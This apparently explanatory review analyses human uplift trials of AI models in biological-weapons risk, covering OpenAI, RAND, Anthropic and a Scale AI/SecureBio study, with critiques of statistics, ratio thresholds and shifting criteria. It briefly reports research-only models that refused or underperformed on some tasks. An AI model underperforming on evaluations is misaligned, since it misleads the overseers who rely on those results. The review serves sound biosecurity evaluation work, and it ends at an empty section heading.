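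This finding is very weak evidence. Only 25 students had the model, so comparing daily users with the rest would mean comparing two groups of about a dozen, and only a very large difference would stand out. Hardly any of the experts were daily users. Combining the cohorts would not solve the problem, because nearly all the daily users would be students with the standard model, while the others would mostly be experts with the research-only model.

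Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether experience with chatbots increases uplift, because people who use them every day might do better or worse on the tasks for other reasons, such as being younger or more comfortable with computers. Researchers would have to calculate the gain from the model separately for experienced and inexperienced people, then compare the two gains. If half the students were experienced, the margin of error on that comparison would be twice as wide as on the students' overall gain, so detecting a difference as large as the overall gain would take four times as many participants as detecting the overall gain.

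Frequent use does not guarantee skill. A student who asks a chatbot to polish essays every day may have no practice at questioning it about a failed experiment. The training may also have taught beginners the most useful habits before the tasks started. The finding is some evidence that daily users do not do dramatically better once everyone has had a short course, but it does not show that prompting skill is unimportant.

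OpenAI told participants in the model arm to use whatever source they found most helpful, so they did not have to use GPT-4. In both cohorts, participants with the model opened fewer web pages on average than those without it, and students appeared to send it more messages than experts did. A small share of each cohort's model arm never used it, while some participants relied on it entirely.

The analysis included everyone, even participants who had access to GPT-4 but didn't use it. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who ignore a chatbot may differ from those who use it, for instance by already knowing the answer. But it also lowers the measured gain. For example, if a fifth of the experts (a made-up figure) had ignored GPT-4 and gained nothing from it, the average gain of 0.88 points would correspond to 1.1 points among those who used it. OpenAI accepted this, reasoning that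 real attackers may also underestimate a model and not use it.

For security reasons, GPT-4 had no tools in the trial, so it could not browse the web or run code. OpenAI thought either ability might have made it noticeably more useful. Participants could look things up themselves, but they had to check GPT-4's answers by hand, including any sources it had invented. The experts' 0.88 points were therefore achieved with a model that did not refuse requests but did less than GPT-4 could have done with full elicitation.

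### The dispute over significance

OpenAI tested five outcome measures on five tasks in two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. If a model had no effect at all, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false positive. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%. None of OpenAI's differences met the corrected threshold.

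However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that "this difference would be statistically significant" if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction. OpenAI did not specify there whether "this difference" refers to the experts, the students or both together, and the footnote contains no p-value.

Marcus argued that the footnote contained the real result. The Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI's obvious question from the start was whether a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test could answer it. In his view, the company had applied a needless correction and hidden an effect, probably by accident, which is the opposite of p-hacking (running tests until one looks significant). He also pointed out that a null result cannot prove that a model has no effect, especially with 25 people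 in each group.

There is a good case for some correction for multiple comparisons, because OpenAI's publication does not name a primary outcome, the main measure researchers choose in advance for judging a trial. Total accuracy, completeness and the number of people scoring at least 8 were all natural choices, and each could be applied to experts, students or everyone. If researchers pick the measure after seeing the data, a 5% threshold no longer limits false positives to 5%, even if the choice seems obvious afterwards.

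But a correction for 50 tests is far too strict for the question that most readers care about. Bonferroni is especially strict when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are, because 50 correlated tests are less likely to produce at least one false positive than 50 independent ones. It also greatly reduces statistical power. By the usual formula, a trial needs about two and a half times as many participants to keep 80% power when the threshold for a one-sided test falls from 5% to 0.1%. A reasonable compromise would have been to test total accuracy once in each cohort, with a threshold of 2.5%. We can't tell from the footnote whether either cohort's result would have met that threshold.

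Even without a correction, the evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests, because OpenAI used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the model's favour. That makes sense for a tripwire, but it makes significance easier to reach. A result that only just passes a one-sided test at 5% would have a p-value of 10% in an ordinary two-sided test. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points had only just passed, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points.

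Marcus also made an argument that needs no statistical correction. On all five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point threshold with the model than without it, and the chance of five coin tosses all coming up tails is one in 32. But the five results aren't independent, as coin tosses are, because the same 50 experts did every task. If chance had put a few unusually able people in the model arm, they could have raised its results on all five tasks, so the pattern is less surprising than a one-in-32 event.

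OpenAI and Marcus agreed more than their dispute over the Bonferroni correction suggests. OpenAI wrote that its results indicated that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also warned that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while in a test for danger a missed effect could do much more harm than a false alarm. Marcus recommended a larger trial with experts and a single test registered in advance. That would resolve the dispute over the correction, but a trial with only experts still could not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of model access.

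OpenAI's summary, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", is still repeated without these qualifications. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites the trial for a mild and non-significant uplift among 100 participants, without separating the cohorts or the two versions of GPT-4. "At most" is also too strong, because the gain of 0.88 points is the trial's best estimate for experts and the true effect could be larger.

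### Why the result differed from RAND's

RAND's teams scored slightly lower with a model than without one, while both of OpenAI's cohorts scored higher. OpenAI suggested that the results differed because its experts had a research-only model, its sample was larger, its scoring was different, and its participants worked alone on short tasks instead of in teams for weeks.

The time participants have may affect how much a model helps them. Each of RAND's participants could spend up to 80 hours on one plan, long enough to search for and find much of what a chatbot might have told them. A model's quick summary could affect the answer more on a task that takes half an hour.

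Model access fits the pattern too. RAND's teams and OpenAI's students both used models with safeguards, and the measured effect was close to zero in both cases. RAND also suggested that every main team include someone with biology experience, so those teams somewhat resemble the group missing from OpenAI's trial, experts with a standard model. But they used other models, worked on a different kind of task and shared the work among three people, so their results can't show how that group would have performed.

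The two trials do not contradict each other. RAND's scores did not rule out moderate gains, and OpenAI observed only small ones. The trials also differed in what they measured. RAND scored whole plans while OpenAI scored individual answers, and a plan can fail even if a model has improved several of the answers that went into it.

### OpenAI's ratings since the trial

OpenAI has since raised its assessment of its models' biological risk. It rated GPT-4o "low" in August 2024 and o1-preview "medium" later that year. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, OpenAI judged that those models did not reach "High", the level it associates with meaningful help for novices. Three months later, in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it announced that it would treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry and turn on the corresponding safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra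 and Sol* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November 2026 and rated it "Critical", the top level, only in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also used the five stages from the 2024 trial to test models without human participants. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it describes giving its models long questions about each stage and having another model grade the answers. Research-only versions seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five stages. This kind of test avoids teaching a new group of participants about biological weapons each time, but like any benchmark, it doesn't measure how well a person could use the answers.

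## Anthropic's planning trials, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial in which people using Claude wrote far better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Refusals had hindered RAND's teams and OpenAI's students, but they had little effect in this trial because everyone in the model arms had a research-only version of Claude. Partly because of the result, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model. The company has since run more trials, mostly with experts, and reports them in its system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests.

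### Plans for acquiring a weapon

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had "basic internet resources", and the others also had one of the two models. Anthropic hired the participants through the outside firms Sepal AI and Mercor. It calls them novices but does not describe their education or experience.

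Participants with Claude could use extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before answering, and a web research tool. Anthropic gave them no guidance on using either, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had trained its participants to prompt a model. Anthropic's trial removed refusals as a barrier but did less than OpenAI's to reduce differences in prompting skill.

The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps of acquisition. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports these gains as 1.70-fold and 2.53-fold. The gain for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53-fold under Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

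Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this result with a 2023 experiment of similar design that found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models. That is probably much of the explanation, because Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 users did the same task without refusals, yet their scores differed by 21 points. But RAND's teams in 2023 used safeguarded models, so the level of access also changed between the two studies.

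### Why 2.53 depends on the internet-only score

Anthropic's ratio works like a risk ratio but compares average rubric scores rather than success rates, so a score of 63% does not mean that 63% of the plans would have worked. The rounded scores give 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52, and the published 2.53 presumably comes from the unrounded scores.

The next table shows how the ratio would change with a different internet-only score. The second column keeps the model arm's score at 63%, and the third keeps it 38 points above the internet-only score.

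| Internet-only score | Ratio if the model arm scores 63% | Ratio if the gain is 38 points | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.25 | 4.17 | 8.33 |
| 22.5% | 2.80 | 2.69 | 4.44 |
| 25% | 2.52 | 2.52 | 4.00 |
| 38% | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

This matters because Anthropic had set its thresholds as ratios. It considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 or below and significantly higher at 5 or above. Opus 4 fell just short of the lower threshold, but would have reached it if the internet-only average had been 2.5 points lower. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would reduce the average by that amount.

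The upper threshold was impossible to reach because the internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a difference in scores, since the largest possible difference was 75 points. If the internet-only group had scored above about 36%, no model could have exceeded even a ratio of 2.8. A ratio threshold therefore becomes harder to reach as the comparison group does better, whatever the model can do.

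The small groups add further uncertainty. Anthropic gives the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but does not define the margins. The result is most precise if 13 points is the spread of individual scores in groups of nine. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so Opus 4 clearly helped, but the true ratio could be above or below 2.8. If 13 points is instead the standard error of each average (the typical error from sampling so few people), the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6, which includes a ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

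### Stricter protections for Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that reached the policy's threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds. It included classifiers for a narrow range of weapons-related content and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch of Opus 4 the policy's "first real test".

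Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8, so taken literally, the trial had shown acceptable risk. Anthropic decided that the result was "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible, given how wide the confidence interval was.

Anthropic also considered evidence from outside the trial. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two automated tests of planning how to obtain a virus; scores below 0.50 would have helped rule out danger. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. However, Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70 and weaker results elsewhere, stayed at the lower ASL-2 standard. The participants given Sonnet 4 used an early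 version that was probably less capable than the released model.

Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", a phrase that Ho and Berg (2025) quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk...*. It could no longer be confident that Opus 4 would not give novices dangerous help, but it did not conclude that the model would. A trial with fewer than a dozen people per group can justify that loss of confidence, but it is too small to establish that the model would give such help.

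#### Testing without the safeguards

A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to know what the model can do without them. If Anthropic had tested Opus 4 with its filters on and found no uplift, the result might have reflected the filters rather than the model's abilities. Users may also find ways around safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could remove them. Anthropic argues that giving trusted testers an unsafeguarded model measures its maximum capabilities more accurately.

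The public has more restricted access to Anthropic's models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected certain biology questions to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In November it released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

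Even a research-only version may fall short of the model's full ability. In 2025, Anthropic's finished models outscored the research-only versions on one of the automated virus tests. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the research-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Human trials take weeks, so Anthropic usually runs them on an early version and uses automated tests to check that the released model is about as capable.

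### Experts and a virus protocol

After Opus 4, Anthropic's published trials used participants with doctorates instead of novices. Anthropic's main remaining question was whether Claude had reached the next threshold, then called ASL-4, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The 2.53-fold and 1.97-fold results therefore come from different people doing different tasks, so the lower number does not mean Claude had become less helpful.

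In the trial described in the Opus 4.5 card (November 2025), PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. According to Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, 10 people had Opus 4.5, 11 had only the internet, and each had 16 working hours. The rubric has 96 points and lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

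Anthropic reported that people using Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 0.668 out of 1 and 5.8 critical failures. Their score was 1.97 times that of the internet-only group, which implies that the internet-only group scored about 0.34. Before the trial, Anthropic had registered that it would treat a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal of growing capability. Opus 4.5 met neither threshold, though the ratio would have reached 2 if the internet-only average had been about 0.005 lower. Anthropic concluded from this trial and its other tests that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

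Anthropic had also run the trial with Opus 4, giving participants two days instead of four. The ratio was only slightly higher with Opus 4.5, at 1.97 compared with 1.82, but the gain in points grew more. Opus 4 added about 22 points to an internet-only score of 27, while Opus 4.5 added about 33 points to a score of 34. Anthropic suggests that the extra time raised the second internet-only score. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier internet-only score would have given a ratio of 2.4, well above the threshold. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but the example shows how much the time limit can affect a ratio.

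The main results from the four trials are below.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 | 4.3 |

Anthropic published the revised figures for Opus 4.5 in the Opus 4.6 card (February 2026) without explaining the change. If the internet-only score stayed the same, a score of 0.61 would give a ratio of 1.8 instead of 1.97. The ten people with Opus 4.6 did worse than the ten with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic called the newer model its strongest for biology. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and differences between two groups of ten could easily account for the rest of the gap.

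#### The Mythos Preview result

People also cite the spring 2026 trial of Mythos Preview as having 33 participants, who scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. Five of the 33 were runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone with software tools. The other 28 were PhD-level biologists without experience in weapons or biodefence. Twelve of them had Mythos Preview, ten had Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet.

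The comparison score is also uncertain. Anthropic shows the average scores only in a chart. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives the lowest as 0.27, for a control group. The chart includes both the new internet-only group of six and the 11 people from the Opus 4.5 trial, so 0.27 and 0.37 may be the averages of different groups. The ratio for Mythos Preview is 2.4 if the comparison score is 0.27 and 1.7 if it is 0.37.

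The count of critical failures avoids this problem. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, fewer than those using any earlier model, and the best protocol had two. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The model alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little on this rubric. Five runs are too few to be sure, though. Anthropic kept its filters in place for the model but concluded that it had not reached the threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

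### A threshold that moved

Mythos Preview's 4.3 critical failures would have met the standard Anthropic registered for Opus 4.5, which was fewer than 4.5. But two months earlier, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had lowered the limit to 1.8. It said further analysis and expert advice had shown that the new figure better represented the difficulties of carrying out a protocol. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also no longer used a ratio of 2 as a criterion for this trial.

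The new limit is reasonable for judging whether a protocol would work, since a single critical failure would ruin it. It is less suitable as an early warning, which should come while the protocols still fail. Anthropic had said in advance that it might change the limit, and it did so before publishing the Mythos Preview result. Even so, a company that sets its own thresholds can change them just as they are about to matter. In 2025 Anthropic had used the same discretion to be more cautious, applying protections to Opus 4 although the model had not crossed the threshold.

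The policy threshold also changed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model once had to "help" attackers make novel weapons, but now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic called this a clarification. It had already acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that, on a literal reading of the threshold, many models gave attackers significant help by making them more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. The critic is still right that the new test is harder to meet.

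### Broader tasks and specialist prompters

Reconstructing a known virus tests how well people can gather and apply published knowledge. To test more original work, Anthropic had 20 molecular biologists with PhDs spend up to 20 hours on reports about novel biological procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The group with Claude scored about twice as high, and scores did not differ significantly between people using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

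Several later exercises had no internet-only arm, so they could not measure uplift, even when Anthropic called them uplift trials. In one, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. The graders found gaps in even the best plans. They also found that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, an error that a more knowledgeable user would be better able to catch.

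In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams of three that combined scientific, operational and language-model expertise, much as RAND had done in 2023. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. As in RAND's study, the teams' opinions of the model may not reliably indicate how much it helped.

The Mythos 5 card also describes an exercise that tests more directly whether good prompting can replace expertise. Six PhD biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

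Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Both results fit the idea that a good model and a skilled prompter can make up for missing expertise. But every team had both, so it is unknown how large the specialists' lead would have been without them. With groups this small, a considerable remaining advantage could also have gone undetected.

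Other findings in the same two cards suggest that expertise still matters. Anthropic concluded from its chemical-weapons tests of Mythos 5 that "the more expertise and model elicitation, the more capability the model provided". Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's science fellows said they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

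### A small laboratory pilot

Anthropic has described one wet-lab trial, which it ran in 2024 with eight people. All of them followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did "surprisingly well", including those without Claude.

Those good results left Claude little room to improve on them, and the pilot was too small to detect anything but an extreme effect. Suppose four people had Claude and four did not. If all four with Claude succeeded at a task and only one of the others did, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.14).

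Anthropic inferred from the good results that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. The company acknowledges that the pilot supports this only for basic tasks. It later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Active Site's eight-week trial with novices gives much better evidence on how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

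### How much weight the trials can bear

The 2025 trial is good evidence that a capable model without safeguards can help people write much better plans. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both raised scores, and the gain was larger with Opus 4, the stronger model. The later trials with experts also found gains. Random variation could explain any one of the smaller differences, but probably not all of them.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Most groups had about ten people, and the time limits, rubrics and participants changed between trials. Anthropic does not mention random assignment or blinded grading in its descriptions of the acquisition and virus trials. If graders knew which plans came from the model arm, their expectations may have influenced the scores.

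Anthropic also chooses the tasks, the thresholds and what to publish. Having Deloitte design and grade some of the trials reduces this problem but does not remove it. Anthropic shares its full assessment with outside testing partners, but it withholds the tasks and some results from publication, with good reason, because they are sensitive. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether a rubric rewards the details that matter or whether a model's long, thorough style earns extra points. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological) urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

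A written plan can overstate or understate what a person could achieve in the laboratory. Someone with a perfect protocol may still fail there, and Anthropic says that the virus in its expert trials is hard to reconstruct even for specialists. But someone with months to spare might correct a critical failure in a first draft by trying the protocol, seeing that it had failed and asking the model why, whereas Anthropic's participants handed in their work after a few days.

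### Other developers

Other large developers have disclosed less about human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, apparently leaving out OpenAI's 2024 studies of older models. Meta appears to have tested whether Llama 4 helped novices, but it did not publish the results or the number of participants. A wet-lab study that OpenAI reported in December 2025 tested how well a model could improve a laboratory procedure, not how much more it helped people than the internet did. OpenAI published comparisons of GPT-5.5 with human experts on biology benchmarks in 2026, as Google had done for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025.

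## The Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices with several models

Anthropic's trials measured how much its own Claude models helped people. In February 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio published a study by Zhang and colleagues in which novices could choose among models from several developers. Novices with models answered hard biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet, and on some tests more accurately than experts. But on several tests, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them.

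### Ten people on written questions, 47 on coding

The study had two cohorts. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of them did a single coding task, either with models or without.

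The tasks came from eight benchmarks and involved no laboratory work. Six of the benchmarks contained written questions, such as why a virology experiment had failed or how to work with human pathogens. The other two contained longer coding and design problems. Participants had up to an hour and a half for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest design problem.

Participants in the model arm could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. They gained access to Claude Opus 4 halfway through, when Anthropic released it. Once an hour, they could also use Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

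These novices lacked biological expertise but not necessarily prompting skill. Some people in both cohorts had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and some were expert red teamers, who probe AI systems for weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate results for these participants, so the study cannot show how much prompting skill mattered. A few participants also had more science experience than the label "non-STEM" suggests. One was studying psychology with a concentration in neuroscience, and another mentioned past wet-lab work.

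The ten people in the non-STEM cohort answered all of the roughly 200 written questions, so most of the results depend on how those ten worked. Participants could use what they learned from a model on later questions that they had to answer without one, which may have reduced the measured uplift. They also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard search. Because people without a model had more searching to do, this may have increased the measured uplift.

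### What the 4.16 figure means

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% in the internet-only arm and just over 17% in the model arm. The model arm did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

However, 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares odds, not success rates. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, then

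odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which fits the reported "over 17%". If the internet-only accuracy was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% in the model arm.

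An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. On the study's pathogen test, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, so accuracy increased about fourfold and the odds of a correct answer about sixfold. If accuracy started at 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times the starting accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues kept the phrase "more accurate" in their listing for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats 4.16 as a plain multiple. The error is small here, but applying the same multiple to a group with higher starting accuracy would greatly overstate the gain.

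*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, argues that the multiple sounds impressive only because the starting accuracy was so low, and that people who answer 17% of questions correctly are still not competent. The first point is right, and it applies to Anthropic's ratios too. But 17% is a poor measure of competence, because on several tests participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten and scored nothing for a partly correct answer. Most model-arm averages for individual tests are also well above 17%, ranging from 25% to 78%. The adjusted figure may describe the chance of success on a typical question, which is lower than the average when some questions are much easier than the rest.

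Low accuracy matters more when a project requires several correct answers in a row. Suppose someone needs three correct answers, has no chance to correct mistakes, and is as accurate on each question as participants were on the pathogen test. The chance of getting all three right would be about 7% with models and 0.1% without them. The person with models would still fail 93% of the time, even though the risk ratio would be over 60.

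Better models and a different kind of task are more likely than generous time limits to explain why this study found a larger effect than earlier ones. The blog post attributes the difference mainly to the time limits, contrasting the result with the "mild or zero uplift" in earlier studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of the written questions had a 90-minute limit, while RAND's participants had up to 80 hours each and gained nothing measurable. Anthropic had also found a large gain in May 2025.

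### Comparison with experts

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Expert virologists scored 22.2% with the internet. Their questions came from their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%. Experts scored higher on the test of molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

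The novices had an advantage in these comparisons, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices' leads of 5.5 points on the virology test and 10.3 on the pathogen test are also uncertain. The 95% margins of error would be about 8 and 11 points even if two people in the model arm attempted each question, which is the more generous reading of the paper's figures. It is safer to conclude that models brought novices to roughly the level of experts without models. Experts with models might have scored much higher, but the study did not include any.

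In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no significant gain for novices who had models from the same period. But *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, points out that a novice might design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Some evidence suggests that models can do their part. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), the source of three of the study's coding tasks, reports that a laboratory robot assembled DNA from scripts written by a version of o4-mini. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models also did better than the internet-only arm on a simulated robot task.

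### The benchmark without a gain

The model arm showed no gain on Long-Form Virology, a six-part design exercise. It averaged 53.4%, against 58.2% in the internet-only arm, and the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the published paper the task was based on. Participants had to interpret the relevant research but not find it, so a model could help them less.

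That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Only about 15 people did the exercise, so the study could easily have missed a real gain. Refusals may also have reduced the benefit. When the researchers gave the exercise to four models without human users, two refused most or all of the requests. Participants could turn to another model, but they might have lost time or received less help. The results also varied within the exercise, with the group with model access doing better on one part and worse on three.

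### Models without the novices

The table compares novices who had models with models answering on their own.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

Other researchers' results fit this pattern. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that o3 alone did about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the virology test. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, while the novices with models in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.7%. Someone who simply copied o3's answer to each question could therefore expect to beat the average participant, who had up to 90 minutes with o3 and several other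 models.

Some of the gap comes from how the study made the comparison. The best model's score shows what someone could have achieved by knowing in advance which model to use, while participants had to choose without seeing any scores. The average model is a fairer comparison for someone who picks one at random, and on the pathogen test it did no better than the novices. Participants also did not all have the same models, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, for example.

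On some tasks, the participants' and models' scores do not measure the same thing. In Long-Form Virology, participants received the key paper, but the models had to find it. The researchers also left a required section out of the participants' instructions by mistake, and scored them on fewer criteria in the last part. They counted each refusal by a model as zero, which lowered the models' average and made the participants look more skilled by comparison.

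The comparison is more informative for the multiple-choice tests, because people and models answered the same kind of question in the same format. But a test question already describes the problem and often lists possible answers, while a novice with a real problem has to work out which details matter before asking anything. A model's score on a single attempt may therefore overstate how much it would help that person. It can also understate it, since a person can ask follow-up questions, give the model missing information and consult a second model.

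Giving models tools also changes the comparison. Liu and colleagues tested agents, models that can use software to carry out a series of steps, on all three ABC-Bench tasks. Every agent beat the median expert on every task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored zero on one of those tasks, both with and without models. The novices with models presumably had access to much of the necessary knowledge, but that was not enough for them to produce a working solution.

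#### Where people added value

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions.

The evidence for that is weak. The study used only 18 questions from this test, so 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers and 21.1% to just under four. A few participants also found the exact questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early. One or two answers found that way could account for the whole lead.

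### Checking, deferring and choosing between models

In the model arm, 80.5% of participants asked a model for a direct answer at least once, but 83.1% tried to verify the output. When comparing answers from different models, 51.9% expressed doubt about which to believe. These figures come from reflections that participants wrote after each task on how they had worked, which a language model labelled for signs of particular behaviour.

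Having several models helped some people notice problems. On one virology question, a participant saw that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about a practical detail and researched further to find out which was right. But resolving such a conflict is harder than noticing it, because a novice may not understand the sources well enough to judge between two confident explanations. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single wrong change to a model's correct answer loses the whole mark.

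Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that others relied on them too little. That would explain why novices scored lower than the models did alone. But they did not randomly assign participants to defer to the models or check their answers. Participants may have checked more when a question was hard or the models disagreed, in which case the lower scores would be due to harder questions rather than to checking.

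Deferring to the model is a good strategy on a test whenever the model is more accurate than the user, but it is riskier in a real project. The models' score of 60.5% on LAB-Bench means they got about two in five questions wrong, and someone who accepts every answer can't catch those errors. Access to models made novices somewhat better at judging which answers to trust, but they were still poor at it. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the internet-only arm.

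Participants may also have misjudged what helped them. They most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. But in the analysis of their reflections, access to models was associated with more corrections of major errors and no clear increase in participants' own explanations or research. The estimate for error correction is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 67 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence of how the models raised accuracy.

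### What the safeguards stopped

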